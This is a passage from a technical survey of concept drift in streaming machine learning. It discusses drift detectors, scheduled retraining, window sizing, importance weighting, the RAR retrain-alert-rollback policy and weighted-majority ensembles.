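These low figures partly reflect a difficult task. The Hoeffding tree kept learning after the change, so some of the rise in errors would have faded before a detector had enough evidence. The changes also varied in size, since moving a rare class to another label affects few predictions. Still, the datasets are real and the dates of the changes are certain, so the results are a better guide to practice than the near-perfect scores detectors can reach on artificial streams with large, clean jumps.

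### The argument that drift detection is ill-posed

Cerqueira and colleagues had to introduce the drift themselves because nobody knows when drift occurred in most recorded data. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue that this reflects a more basic problem, that drift detection is ill-posed because the data do not determine whether drift has occurred.

A detector compares examples from different periods, so its result depends on where those periods begin and end. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl illustrate this with a single normally distributed variable that has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises steadily from 0 at time 0 to 10 at time 100.

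Suppose a detector cuts this record in the middle. The earlier half averages about 2.5 and the later half about 7.5, a difference of 5. If the detector cuts at time 90 instead, the later part averages 9.5, close to the final distribution. But the earlier part covers nine-tenths of the climb and averages 4.5, so the difference is again 5. When the climb is steady, every cut gives the same difference, half the true distance from start to end. Each part also looks more spread out than the process was at any one time. With the cut in the middle, each half has a standard deviation of about 1.8.

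Comparing only the first ten and the last ten time steps would give a difference of 9, much closer to the truth. But an analyst would have to know that the change was slow and steady to choose those windows. If the mean had jumped to 10 and back in between, the comparison would miss the change.

A detector would probably still raise an alarm as the mean climbs, and Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl do not claim otherwise. The example is a better argument against using an alarm to measure when the concept changed and by how much, because the mean moved continuously and the change therefore has no single correct date.

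Researchers treat a drift detector as a classifier that outputs "drift" or "no drift", and even report its accuracy, but for recorded streams they rarely know whether drift occurred. They therefore tend to judge the detector indirectly, by whether a model that retrains after its alarms becomes more accurate. *The Window Dilemma* calls this inference a fallacy. Incorrect alarms may also improve the model's accuracy, because retraining on recent data often helps whether or not the alarm was correct. Cerqueira and colleagues object that the same practice confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt.

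In the experiments for *The Window Dilemma*, for example, naive Bayes alone was right 76.3% of the time on the electricity data, and 82.4% of the time with DDM, which reset the model after each alarm. This improvement does not show that DDM found real drifts, because resetting the model every 60 examples, regardless of the data, raised its accuracy to 86.3%. Part of the reason is that neighbouring examples in such streams often have the same label, which helps any model that concentrates on recent examples.

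Gains in accuracy are therefore poor evidence that a detector works, but "ill-posed" is too strong a word for drift detection as a whole. Whether the error rates in two windows differ by more than chance would explain is a well-defined question, and ADWIN tests this with a stated risk of error, provided the results are independent. Researchers can also check for false alarms on shuffled data, where the order carries no information. But they usually cannot check whether the concept changed at a particular time, or whether the change was important enough to act on.

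### Detectors against scheduled retraining

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl then used prequential evaluation on 11 recorded streams to test whether learners with drift detectors predict better than learners that ignore drift. They paired naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees with DDM, ADWIN and two input-only detectors, and erased the model after each alarm. They also tested two forests that learn continuously from each example. The adaptive random forest has a detector for each tree and replaces trees that start to fail, while the aggregated Mondrian forest has no detectors.

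They compared these with ordinary random forests, which cannot learn from one example at a time and must be retrained from scratch. One version learned from the first examples in the stream and never changed. Two others were retrained at fixed intervals, one on only the most recent batch and the other on everything seen so far. The interval was 50 examples on most streams, 500 on the two insect streams and 5,000 on forest cover. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for seven of the 22 methods. Its last row gives each method's median rank among all 22.

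| Stream | Tree with DDM | Tree with ADWIN | Adaptive forest | Mondrian forest | Static forest | Forest retrained on latest batch | Forest retrained on all data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 86.1 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 62.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
| Forest cover | 85.3 | 79.0 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Insects, abrupt | 60.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
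| Insects, incremental | 52.5 | 52.8 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Keystroke | 70.6 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 51.9 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Luxembourg | 90.2 | 85.0 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| MIRS | 63.7 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| NOAA weather | 71.4 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| Ozone | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Rialto | 41.5 | 44.5 | 72.8 | 82.8 | 14.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
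| Yoga | 54.6 | 54.8 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 79.0 |
| Median rank | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

The static forest ranked poorly, which confirms that some form of updating usually helps. The scheduled forests did much better than the single trees with detectors, and the forest that kept all its old data did slightly better overall than the one that discarded it. This is some evidence against the common assumption that a model should discard old data after drift, although the forest that did so performed better on both insect streams.

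The adaptive forest had the best median rank, but it could learn from each label immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for the next retraining. The researchers repeated the test, updating both continuously learning forests only when the ordinary forests were retrained. The adaptive forest's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover and from 72.8% to 63.3% on Rialto. On each of the 11 streams, one of the two ordinary forests now had the highest accuracy of the four.

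At least one of the two scheduled forests won on every stream, but that somewhat overstates their advantage, since nobody would know in advance which one to use. The forest retrained on all data beat the adaptive forest on eight streams, and the one retrained on the latest batch beat it on seven. The repeated test is probably more realistic for a business whose labels arrive in batches, while the original test is more realistic where each label arrives immediately.

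The larger problem is that most of these comparisons change both the learner and the updating method, and a forest would usually beat a single tree even without drift. The fairest comparisons keep the learner fixed. The Hoeffding tree had a median rank of 13 on its own, 13 when the researchers erased it at fixed intervals, 12 with ADWIN and 9 with DDM, so DDM helped here. Naive Bayes ranked 17 on its own, 16 with ADWIN, 14 with DDM and 12 when erased at fixed intervals. D3, an input-only detector, brought both learners to 9 when it used a Hoeffding tree to tell old inputs from new. The experiment did not include an ordinary random forest retrained only after alarms, which would have most directly tested whether retraining after alarms works better than retraining on a schedule.

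The results therefore support the researchers' more modest conclusion that the choice of classifier often matters more than whether it has a drift detector, but they do not show that detectors are useless to a given classifier.

### What an alarm is good for

The comparison also leaves out the money and work that labelling and retraining require. The Rialto stream has 82,250 examples, so a forest retrained every 50 examples is retrained more than 1,600 times, and the version that keeps all past examples has to process a longer history each time. A company that must pay for its labels, or a hospital that has to check every new version of a model before using it on patients, could not work this way. For them, a detector that is somewhat less accurate than constant retraining may be the better choice if they can use it to decide when retraining can wait.

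Besides helping to maintain accuracy, a drift alarm gives someone a reason to look for the cause of the change. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, a model that retrains every night may adjust so smoothly that nobody repairs the thermometer. If investigators begin to mislabel payments, scheduled retraining will teach the model their mistakes. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl write that their findings do not make drift detection pointless. They think its present purpose is misplaced, and want methods that find where and how the data are changing, not only when.

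An ordinary error-based alarm does little to distinguish virtual drift from real drift. The subscription business would see more errors whether more students had joined or the students had changed their behaviour. Oda's method tries to separate the two by training two classifiers to tell old examples from recent ones. The first receives only the inputs, as in D3, and measures virtual drift. The second also receives the true label. If the label helps to tell old from recent among examples with the same inputs, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed, which is real drift. When the old and new inputs barely overlap, the method reports that the two periods are not comparable.

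In Oda's tests, the method detected every drift and correctly identified its type. It gave no false alarms in 40 runs, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. It took 500 to 1,650 examples to respond, considerably more than DDM usually needed. Late labels postponed the detection of real drift by exactly the length of the delay. With labels 1,000 examples late, for instance, an alarm that had taken 1,300 examples took 2,300. Late labels did not affect the detection of virtual drift.

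Knowing the type of drift would have saved labels. Oda assumed that each retraining requires 2,000 labels. On a stream whose rule changed completely, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. On the stream with pure virtual drift, it raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, and a policy of retraining only after real drift would have saved all 2,000 labels. That policy is suitable only if the model already predicts the new inputs well, as this one did.

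## Forgetting, retraining and rolling back

A company that retrains a model also has to choose which data to train it on. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl retrained forests at intervals and found that keeping all the old data usually worked better than using only the latest batch, but not on the electricity and insect streams. Old examples add evidence, but some may follow a rule that no longer holds.

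### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a classifier learns from the latest n examples, and its error, beyond the minimum that no classifier could avoid, is

error = a/√n + bn.

The first term is sampling error. Like the uncertainty of any average, it is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. The second term is the error caused by outdated examples. If the probability that an example's label is out of date rises by 2b with each step back in time, the average share of outdated labels in the window is about bn, because the average example is n/2 steps old.

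A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, b − a/(2n^(3/2)), equals zero, which gives

n = (a/2b)^(2/3).

With a = 1 and b = 0.0001, the best window has about 292 examples. The sampling error is then 5.8% and old examples add 2.9%, for a total of 8.8% (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Without drift, 10,000 examples would bring the error down to 1%. If the drift is eight times faster, the best window shrinks to about 73 examples and the total error doubles to 17.5%.

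A rough estimate of the speed of drift is enough to choose the window length, because at the slower speed, a window half or twice the best length raises the error only to about 10%.

Helmbold and Long proved limits of this kind in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (1994). They assumed that P(X) stays fixed, that labels contain no noise, and that the correct rule belongs to a known family and moves only slightly between examples. For some families, including straight-line boundaries, they showed that no algorithm can keep its error below ε if the rule moves faster than a constant times ε²/d, where d measures the family's flexibility. The unavoidable error therefore grows with the square root of the drift speed, so drift that is eight times faster raises it 2.8-fold. The simple model gives a cube root because it allows for noisy labels. Without noise, sampling error falls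 in proportion to 1/n, and the same calculation gives a square root. Barve and Long later proved a cube-root limit for the noisy case.

These results concern slow, steady change. Once enough examples have arrived after an abrupt drift, the best window starts at the point of change, which ADWIN is designed to find.

A window also discards everything of the same age, including examples that are still correct. If only the rule for foreign payments has changed, last year's domestic payments are still worth keeping. *PEARL* (2026) calculates how much selective forgetting could help a system that learns users' preferences. The system represents its inputs in 128 dimensions, and a typical drift affects about five of them. Discounting all the old data makes the system less certain in every dimension. Forgetting only in the five that changed gives the same recovery there with roughly a twenty-fifth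 of the added uncertainty. This is a best case, because it assumes the system knows which dimensions have drifted. In the experiments, a competing method that discounted everything scored 6 points lower than PEARL's.

### Reweighting old examples after virtual drift

After pure virtual drift, the old labels are still correct, but the old examples come in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each old example the weight

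w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and training a model to minimise the weighted sum of its losses, Σ w(x_i) × loss_i. An input x occurs in the old data with probability P_old(x), and multiplying by the weight turns this into P_new(x). Since P(Y|X) has not changed, the weighted average loss on old examples is an estimate of the loss on new ones.

In the subscription business, the mix of households and students moved from 95/5 to 60/40. Each old household gets a weight of 0.6/0.95 = 0.63 and each old student a weight of 0.4/0.05 = 8. A record of 1,000 old customers then counts as 600 households and 400 students, but it still contains only 50 real students. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information is left, and here it falls by nearly three quarters, from 1,000 to about 280.

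No new labels are necessary. The weights can come from a classifier like D3's, which learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p).

Importance weighting fails where there are no old data. If 10% of the new customers are companies and there were none before, P_old is zero for companies, and there is no old example to weight. Even if one of the 1,000 old customers were a company, its weight would be 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the new model's predictions for every company would be based on that one example. In such cases the business has to collect labels for the new companies.

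When the old and new inputs overlap, the benefit of reweighting the old data depends on the model. In Hinder and colleagues' example of the square, no straight line fits both halves. If the old data had included a few points from the right half, weighting them heavily would have moved the line to where it was now needed. Reweighting would do little for a decision tree that already fits both halves, and may make it worse by reducing the effective sample size.

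Weighting does more harm than good if the students have also changed their behaviour, because it gives their outdated answers eight times the weight. Label shift is a kind of real drift that old data can still correct for if the new class frequencies are known. In the earlier example, fraud rose from 1% to 10% of payments, which multiplied the overall odds of fraud by 11. Multiplying the old model's odds by 11 for every payment raises its estimated probability of fraud, when the warning signal is present, from 0.14 to the correct 0.64 without retraining.

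### Adding knowledge and replacing it

For most other real drift, a model needs new labels from the inputs whose classes have changed. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, studied how much of the old model can be kept after each kind of drift. They began with two existing methods, one of which, Dynse, keeps a pool of classifiers and chooses among them for each new case by their results on similar recent cases. A large window of recent cases suits virtual drift because it covers more of the current concept, and a small one suits real drift because outdated cases leave it sooner. The user must set the window size in advance, so Dynse handles one kind of drift well at a time.

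The other method describes each class by a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters:

P(x | class) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k),

where cluster k has centre μ_k, spread Σ_k and share π_k. Bayes' theorem turns these densities into class probabilities. Take the earlier example of genuine payments clustered around 30 euros and frauds around 200. If customers start to make genuine payments of about 800 euros, the mixture needs another genuine cluster at 800, but the two old clusters are still right. If payments near 200 euros become genuine, the fraud cluster there is wrong and has to go.

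Oliveira and colleagues saw both situations in artificial data. When points began to arrive in a new region, Dynse, using naive Bayes classifiers, drew one class's boundary in the wrong place and had to unlearn part of it. The mixture's old clusters stayed valid, except for a few created by noise, so it only had to add to them. On a stream where the true boundary also moved, the mixture adapted faster than Dynse, but a cluster left over from the old concept remained in the other class's region and caused errors.

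The amount of forgetting should therefore depend on the share of the input space that has changed class. On the streams where the two classes swapped, this share was almost 90% at each drift. On the virtual-drift streams it was between 23% and 35%, with newly occupied regions counted as changed.

OGMMF-VRD treats these cases differently. It fits a Gaussian mixture to a first batch of data and updates it with every labelled example. If an example falls outside every existing cluster, the method can create a new one. After a small real drift it adjusts its clusters, and after a severe one it resets the model. It needs a noise filter because a single mislabelled payment of 800 euros looks the same as the first payment from a new region. An earlier version without the filter created clusters in the wrong places.

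On seven synthetic and three recorded datasets, OGMMF-VRD had the best average accuracy and running time of the methods compared. The synthetic results are the most relevant to distinguishing virtual from real drift, because only those datasets have known drifts. OGMMF-VRD accepts only numerical inputs and needs a steady supply of labels.

### Concepts that return and conditions that stay

OGMMF-VRD also stores past mixtures, an idea that goes back to Widmer and Kubat's store of old rules. If last December's shopping habits return, a stored mixture can be used immediately, whereas a new one would need weeks of labelled data. If a new concept only resembles an old one, starting from the stored mixture can still be better than starting from scratch.

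The risk is retrieving the wrong model, or data that come partly from another concept. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) shows that a small bias in old data can build up into a large error when a learner reuses them repeatedly. Unlike random errors, a bias does not average out as data accumulate. With 100 examples and the a/√n term from above, the sampling error is 10%, and a bias of 2 points hardly matters. With 10,000 examples pooled from many Decembers, the sampling error is 1%, and the same bias is twice that. A company that reuses old data should therefore keep testing them against fresh labels, even when they have worked well before.

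In a factory, old conditions may persist alongside new ones. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied machines at the engineering company Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. A model predicting maintenance needs had to learn each new configuration while the earlier ones were still running. Any training window short enough to focus on the newest configuration would have dropped examples of products Bosch was still making.

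Retraining on the full history would avoid this, but the machines produce too much sensor data to keep. Training a neural network further on only the new data, known as fine-tuning, leads to catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the new configuration, and without old examples in the training data, nothing stops those adjustments from ruining its predictions for old configurations. Methods that limit this loss are called continual learning.

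Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation and compared it with fine-tuning, online learning, domain adaptation (which adjusts a model to a new input distribution) and a separate model for each configuration. On real industrial data, the continual-learning methods predicted better than these baselines, and indicators related to maintenance cost were more than 40% lower. This result applies to a company that cannot store its past data, and does not show that continual learning would beat full retraining at a company that can.

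*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover some of the missing history from the network itself. Under certain kinds of training, a network's boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its final weights therefore carry information about those examples, and a computer can search for inputs that would have led to the same weights. Mixing these reconstructions with the new data produced large gains on public image datasets and on data from precision machining at Bosch. The method suits a factory that deleted its records to save space, but being able to reconstruct records is a problem if a company had to delete them for confidentiality.

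### When an update is worth its cost

Retraining uses computing power, labels and people's time. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed in 2015 to treat an update as an investment that has to earn a return. In its simplest form, retraining pays if

Δ × H > ρ,

where Δ is the accuracy it would recover, H is the number of predictions before the next drift, and ρ is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. If retraining would recover 5 percentage points for the next 2,000 predictions, it would prevent 100 errors. That is a good deal for a shop whose retraining costs as much as ten bad forecasts, and a poor one for a hospital whose safety checks on the new model cost as much as 500 wrong predictions.

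Neither Δ nor H is known in advance. The recent fall in accuracy can be a very poor estimate of Δ, as it would be for the payments whose probability of fraud fell from 90% to 70%.

Cheaper updates can change when updating is worthwhile. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) forecasts the load on cloud computers and makes one small adjustment to its model when a drift detector raises an alarm. It achieved more than half the error reduction of constant updating at a fifth of the cost. Whether this selective updating is the better choice depends on B, the value of the error reduction from constant updating, and C, the cost of constant updating. Constant updating is worth B − C, while selective updating is worth 0.5B − 0.2C, assuming exactly half the benefit and a fifth of the cost. Selective updating is therefore best when C is between 0.625B and 2.5B. Constant updating is better below that range, and not updating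 is better above it.

### Alerts and rollbacks

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a more cautious procedure, called RAR, with four possible actions: continue with the current model, retrain it, alert an operator, or roll back to the earlier version. It retrains only if the situation passes three "gates":

- a drift detector has raised an alarm;
- labels have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training window;
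- the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 5 percentage points in the main experiments, from its level before the drift.

If the detector has raised an alarm but one of the other gates fails, RAR alerts an operator and keeps the current model.

A retrained model then has to pass a two-stage trial, which software engineers call a canary. It first handles a fifth of the incoming cases. If it does well enough, it handles all of them while the old model runs in the background for comparison. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it is worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the input data look corrupted. To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also be correct in more of the cases where only one of the two is correct. If the new model is correct in 60 of these cases and the old model in 40, for instance, the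 test statistic is (60 − 40)/√100 = 2, above the required 1.

The researchers ran RAR on 13 streams, eight recorded and five made by adding drift or corruption to recorded ones. Labels arrived 800 examples late. Each policy earned one point per correct prediction and lost ρ points per retraining, 0.05ρ per alert and 0.2ρ per rollback. Of the six baselines, one did nothing, one only sent alerts, one retrained every 2,700 examples, one retrained after every ADWIN alarm, one did the same with a canary, and one retrained after an alarm only if Δ × H was at least ρ.

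The researchers predicted that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies and would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was heavily penalized or inputs were corrupted. This prediction failed. When a retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction (ρ = 1), scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had the top score on every stream, with ties on one stream that had little or no drift. On forest cover, for example, alarm-triggered retraining scored about 401,000 and RAR 372,000, while doing nothing scored 237,000.

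RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat all three alternatives (doing nothing, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining) within some range of retraining costs.

| Stream | Range of ρ |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity with brief corruption, then swapped labels | 41–1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146–1,706 |
| Forest cover with gradually changing labels | 162–1,984 |
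| Electricity with swapped labels | 237–961 |

Below each range, retraining was cheap enough that doing it frequently worked best, and above it, doing nothing was better. The four streams with such a range come from only two datasets, so they are not fully independent. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether there was one depended on which cases happened to go to the new model during its trial.

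The baseline that compared Δ × H with ρ did better against RAR, beating it on 10 of the 13 streams at ρ = 1 and ρ = 10. At ρ = 1,000, RAR won on five and lost on seven. Two of RAR's five wins, both on forest-cover data, were very large because the baseline had almost stopped retraining, so they reflect the baseline's crude estimate of H as much as any strength of RAR.

RAR's problems come partly from the time its precautions take. Because labels arrive late and each new model goes through a two-stage trial, a full update takes about 6,390 examples from the start of the drift. On a stream whose rule switched back and forth every 2,253 examples, each new model was out of date before its trial finished, and RAR did worse than doing nothing in 25 of 30 runs. On an insect stream with at least 25,497 examples between changes, it beat alarm-triggered retraining even at ρ = 1. Anyone considering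 such a procedure should first compare the length of its cycle with the usual time between drifts.

The canary was also too strict for these streams. Removing it from RAR, which also removes the rollbacks, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams at ρ = 1. Adding it to alarm-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11. On forest cover it rejected up to 57 new models in a run, many of which would have been improvements. If the data keep changing, even a careful comparison of models on a few hundred cases is a poor guide to how they will perform on the next 10,000.

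RAR did retrain less often without cause. Over 30 runs on the electricity stream with swapped labels, it retrained 60 times before the swap, while alarm-triggered retraining did so 510 times. Some of those retrainings may have been justified, because the electricity data also drift on their own. But the difference would matter more to a hospital than it does in a score that penalizes each retraining by one point.

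### Why retraining on corrupted data is an error

Suppose the thermometer that reads two degrees too high is in a cold store, where goods spoil above 5 degrees. A model retrained on the new readings learns a limit of 7 degrees and predicts correctly while the fault lasts. Once an engineer repairs the thermometer, the model wrongly classifies goods kept at 6 degrees as safe.

An error-based detector cannot distinguish this fault from ordinary real drift, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* calls adapting to it an error because the model should still learn the same relation between temperature and spoilage. If nobody can repair the thermometer, adapting may still be the best option. Adapting helps less when a fault replaces the readings with random numbers, because no model can recover the lost temperatures. Corrupted labels can also make the canary trial misleading, because a new model that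 has learned the investigators' mistakes will score better than the old one when the same investigators label the trial data.

RAR checks the inputs for signs of corruption, such as a feature whose average is more than three standard deviations from its usual value, too many missing entries, or a reading stuck at one number. These checks are immediate but, like other input-only tests, can also flag genuine changes.

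To test the rollbacks, the researchers corrupted a stream of flight records subtly enough to escape these checks. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back at least one model for poor performance after the corruption began. It still scored about 25,800 points less than alarm-triggered retraining, out of some 327,000. The corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so models that had adapted to it never had to handle repaired inputs, which is when the damage from retraining on corrupted data would have shown. RAR also trained its models on fewer examples than the other policies did, which hurt the type of decision tree they all used.

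After a rollback caused by temporary corruption, RAR blocks retraining until 200 consecutive inputs look clean or a time limit expires. The researchers compared this rule with a fixed pause of 5,000 examples on a stream with a block of corrupted inputs, then 500 clean ones, then real drift. In all 30 runs, the fixed pause was still blocking retraining when the real drift arrived, while RAR allowed it. Accuracy was 67.0% with RAR and 62.5% with the fixed pause. The researchers had designed this stream after an earlier one showed no benefit. The result also depends on the stream's timing, because both versions would still have been blocking retraining if the drift had come 200 examples sooner.

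## What reweighting a fixed set of classifiers can and cannot do

A company that wants to avoid the cost and delay of retraining can train several classifiers in advance and let them vote as an ensemble. When the data drift, it changes only the weights of the votes. It still needs recent labels to judge which classifiers are doing well.

The argument against relying on reweighting is that a new concept may need a rule that no combination of the existing classifiers' votes can supply. Each classifier keeps the rule it learned from its training data, so new weights change which votes prevail but not how any classifier votes. If the new concept does need such a rule, no choice of weights can restore the lost accuracy, however many labels the company collects.

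Kuncheva (2004), in *Classifier Ensembles for Changing Environments*, warns that the classifiers in a fixed ensemble can become outdated, which may leave it "without a single adequate expert". Kuncheva compares reweighting them to betting on horses with advice from friends, where the gambler tracks whose tips to trust but never teaches the friends anything. The reweighting algorithms avoided this problem in their original setting because their ensembles included every possible classifier for the task.

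### When no member has the right rule

Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three classifiers predict "yes" above 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The true boundary then moves to 0.7.

All three members output "yes" for every input above 0.4, so their votes are the same at 0.5, where the correct label is now "no", and at 0.9, where it is "yes". Any rule based on the votes alone must therefore give every input above 0.4 the same label. "Yes" is wrong between 0.4 and 0.7, and "no" is wrong above 0.7, so the rule misclassifies at least 30% of inputs either way.

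The same reasoning gives a minimum for any ensemble. Group the inputs by the pattern of votes v that they receive. The best possible rule picks the more common class in each group, so

minimum error = Σ_v min[P(v, yes), P(v, no)].

In the example, the three groups below 0.4 contribute nothing and the group above it contributes min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3.

Weighted voting allows even fewer rules than this formula. With three members and no ties or negative weights, either one member outweighs the other two together or any two can outvote the third. So whatever weights the company chooses, it can only follow one of the three members or take a simple majority, which makes four possible rules. Here the simple majority is the same as the member with its boundary at 0.3. The best of these rules is to follow the member with its boundary at 0.4, which errs on exactly 30% of inputs.

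A new classifier trained on only 50 recent examples would do far better. If it placed its boundary midway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" among those examples, it would misclassify about 1% of inputs on average.

The proof assumes that the members provide only votes. If they also report probabilities that rise with the input, the company can use those probabilities to distinguish an input of 0.5 from one of 0.9, and could correct the boundary by requiring a higher probability before answering "yes". Reweighting alone would still not help, because every member reports a probability above 50% for inputs above 0.4, so any weighted average of those probabilities is also above 50%.

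A combination that can reverse votes is also more powerful. Suppose the boundary is at 0.3 and the two classes swap. Reversing the vote of the member at 0.3 gives the right answer every time, whereas with ordinary weights the ensemble is wrong on at least 90% of inputs.

### When the right member has too little weight

Reweighting can also fail when one member is perfect. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes the best-known method. Every member starts with a weight of 1, and the ensemble predicts the class with the larger total weight. When the true answer arrives, the algorithm multiplies each wrong member's weight by β, a fixed number below 1, such as ½.

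Kuncheva tested this algorithm on Schlimmer and Granger's STAGGER objects, with 40 cases for each definition. The first two definitions were again "small and red" and "green or circular", but the third was "small or large". The ensemble had three perfect experts, A, B and C, one for each definition. Following the right expert in each stage would have given 100% accuracy, but Weighted Majority failed to recover after the first switch.

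The reason is how far B's weight falls behind A's. There are 27 kinds of object. Three are small and red, 15 are green or circular, and one, the small red circle, fits both definitions. The two definitions therefore give different labels to 2 + 14 = 16 kinds. While the first definition holds, B is wrong in 16 of every 27 cases, or about 24 times in 40, and its weight falls to β²⁴. With β = ½, that is about one 17-millionth of A's weight.

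After the switch, A makes mistakes at the same rate, so its weight takes about 40 more cases to fall to B's level. By then the definition is about to change again. In the meantime the ensemble follows A and is right in only 11 of 27 cases (41%). In the last stage, C's weight becomes the largest after about 37 of the 40 cases.

A smaller β would not help, because it would also have increased B's deficit. If two experts are each perfect in their own period and the mix of inputs stays the same, recovery takes as long as the old concept lasted, so an ensemble that had worked well for a year would need another year to switch.

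Winnow, an older algorithm by Littlestone, recovered quickly in the same test. It changes the weights only when the ensemble as a whole is wrong, doubling the weights of the members that were right and halving the others (in general, it multiplies or divides by a factor α).

In the first stage, B and C outvote A the first time they are both wrong. The weights of A, B and C become 2, ½ and ½, so A outweighs the other two together. The ensemble then makes no more mistakes, so the weights stay the same for the rest of the stage. After the switch, the ensemble initially makes the same mistakes as A. If A alone is wrong, the weights return to 1, 1 and 1. The next time A and C are both wrong, the weights become ½, 2 and ½, so B outweighs the other two together after only two ensemble mistakes.

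Kuncheva concludes that taking the ensemble's accuracy into account is decisive. But Littlestone and Warmuth's original Weighted Majority also does this, since it changes the weights only after the ensemble makes a mistake. With β = ½, it would make at most four mistakes in the second stage. The version that fails to recover in Kuncheva's test updates the weights after every case.

### What the mistake bound promises

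Littlestone and Warmuth prove a limit on the number of mistakes that holds for both versions and for any sequence of cases. Each time the ensemble errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and the algorithm multiplies that part by β. The total therefore falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. With n members, it starts at n, so after M mistakes it is at most n[(1 + β)/2]^M. A member that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least β^m, which cannot exceed the total. Solving for M gives

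M ≤ [ln n + m ln(1/β)] / ln[2/(1 + β)].

With β = ½, the bound is M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n). Doubling the number of members raises it by only 2.41 mistakes.

The bound depends much more on m, the number of mistakes the best single member makes over the whole sequence. In the first 80 STAGGER cases, A and B each make about 24 mistakes, so the bound for the ensemble is 61 mistakes. The version that failed to switch made about 24, which is well within that. The bound therefore does not guarantee that an ensemble will do as well as a method that switches members at the right moment.

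The bound is also weak when every member is poor. In the threshold example, the best member makes about 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so the bound allows 727, more than the 500 expected from coin tosses. That is the worst case, and the algorithm would probably do much better on ordinary data.

Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a randomised version, which follows one member chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. Its long-run error rate can come as close as desired to that of the best member. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that the best randomised method has half the mistake bound of the best deterministic one, up to negligible terms. But a better bound cannot lower the 30% minimum in the threshold example, which applies to every rule based on the votes. Littlestone and Warmuth say that the pool should contain at least one member able to handle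 the data.

### Following the best member as it changes

There are good solutions to slow switching. Littlestone and Warmuth's own, WML, stops reducing a member's weight once it is at or below a small fraction, γ/n, of the total. With γ = 0.1, β = ½ and three members, B's weight in the STAGGER test would stop at 1/32 instead of falling to one 17-millionth. Even with updates after every case, B would take control about ten cases after the switch instead of 40.

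Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the ensemble with an ideal predictor that uses the best member in each period. In their Fixed-Share algorithm, every member passes a small fraction of its weight to the others after each case, so none falls too far behind. If the best member changes k times in ℓ cases, the ensemble's extra loss is at most of the order of

k log n + k log(ℓ/k).

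Roughly, the first term is the extra loss from having to learn which member is now best, and the second is the extra loss from having to learn when the change happened. The user has to choose the fraction of weight to share, but Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* proposes a way to tune it automatically.

These methods are especially useful when concepts return. Kolter and Maloof (2007) explain in *Dynamic Weighted Majority* that a later method by Bousquet and Warmuth reduces the penalty for each switch if the best member always comes from a small group. Suppose only three of 1,000 members are ever best, and the lead changes 20 times. Finding the right member among all 1,000 each time incurs a penalty of 20 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 199 units. Identifying the three useful members once incurs about 27 units, and choosing among them 20 times adds 32, for a total of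 59.

A fixed set that includes a December classifier could therefore work well for a card company whose customers return to the same shopping habits every December. But Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee compares the ensemble only with the best member in each period. In the threshold example, that member is wrong 30% of the time after the boundary moves, so even perfect tracking would leave the error at 30%.

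### Larger pools and weights that depend on the input

A larger pool is more likely to contain the new rule. If the threshold ensemble had 101 members with boundaries at 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, the member at 0.70 would match the new rule after the move to 0.7. Starting from equal weights, Weighted Majority would make at most 16 mistakes.

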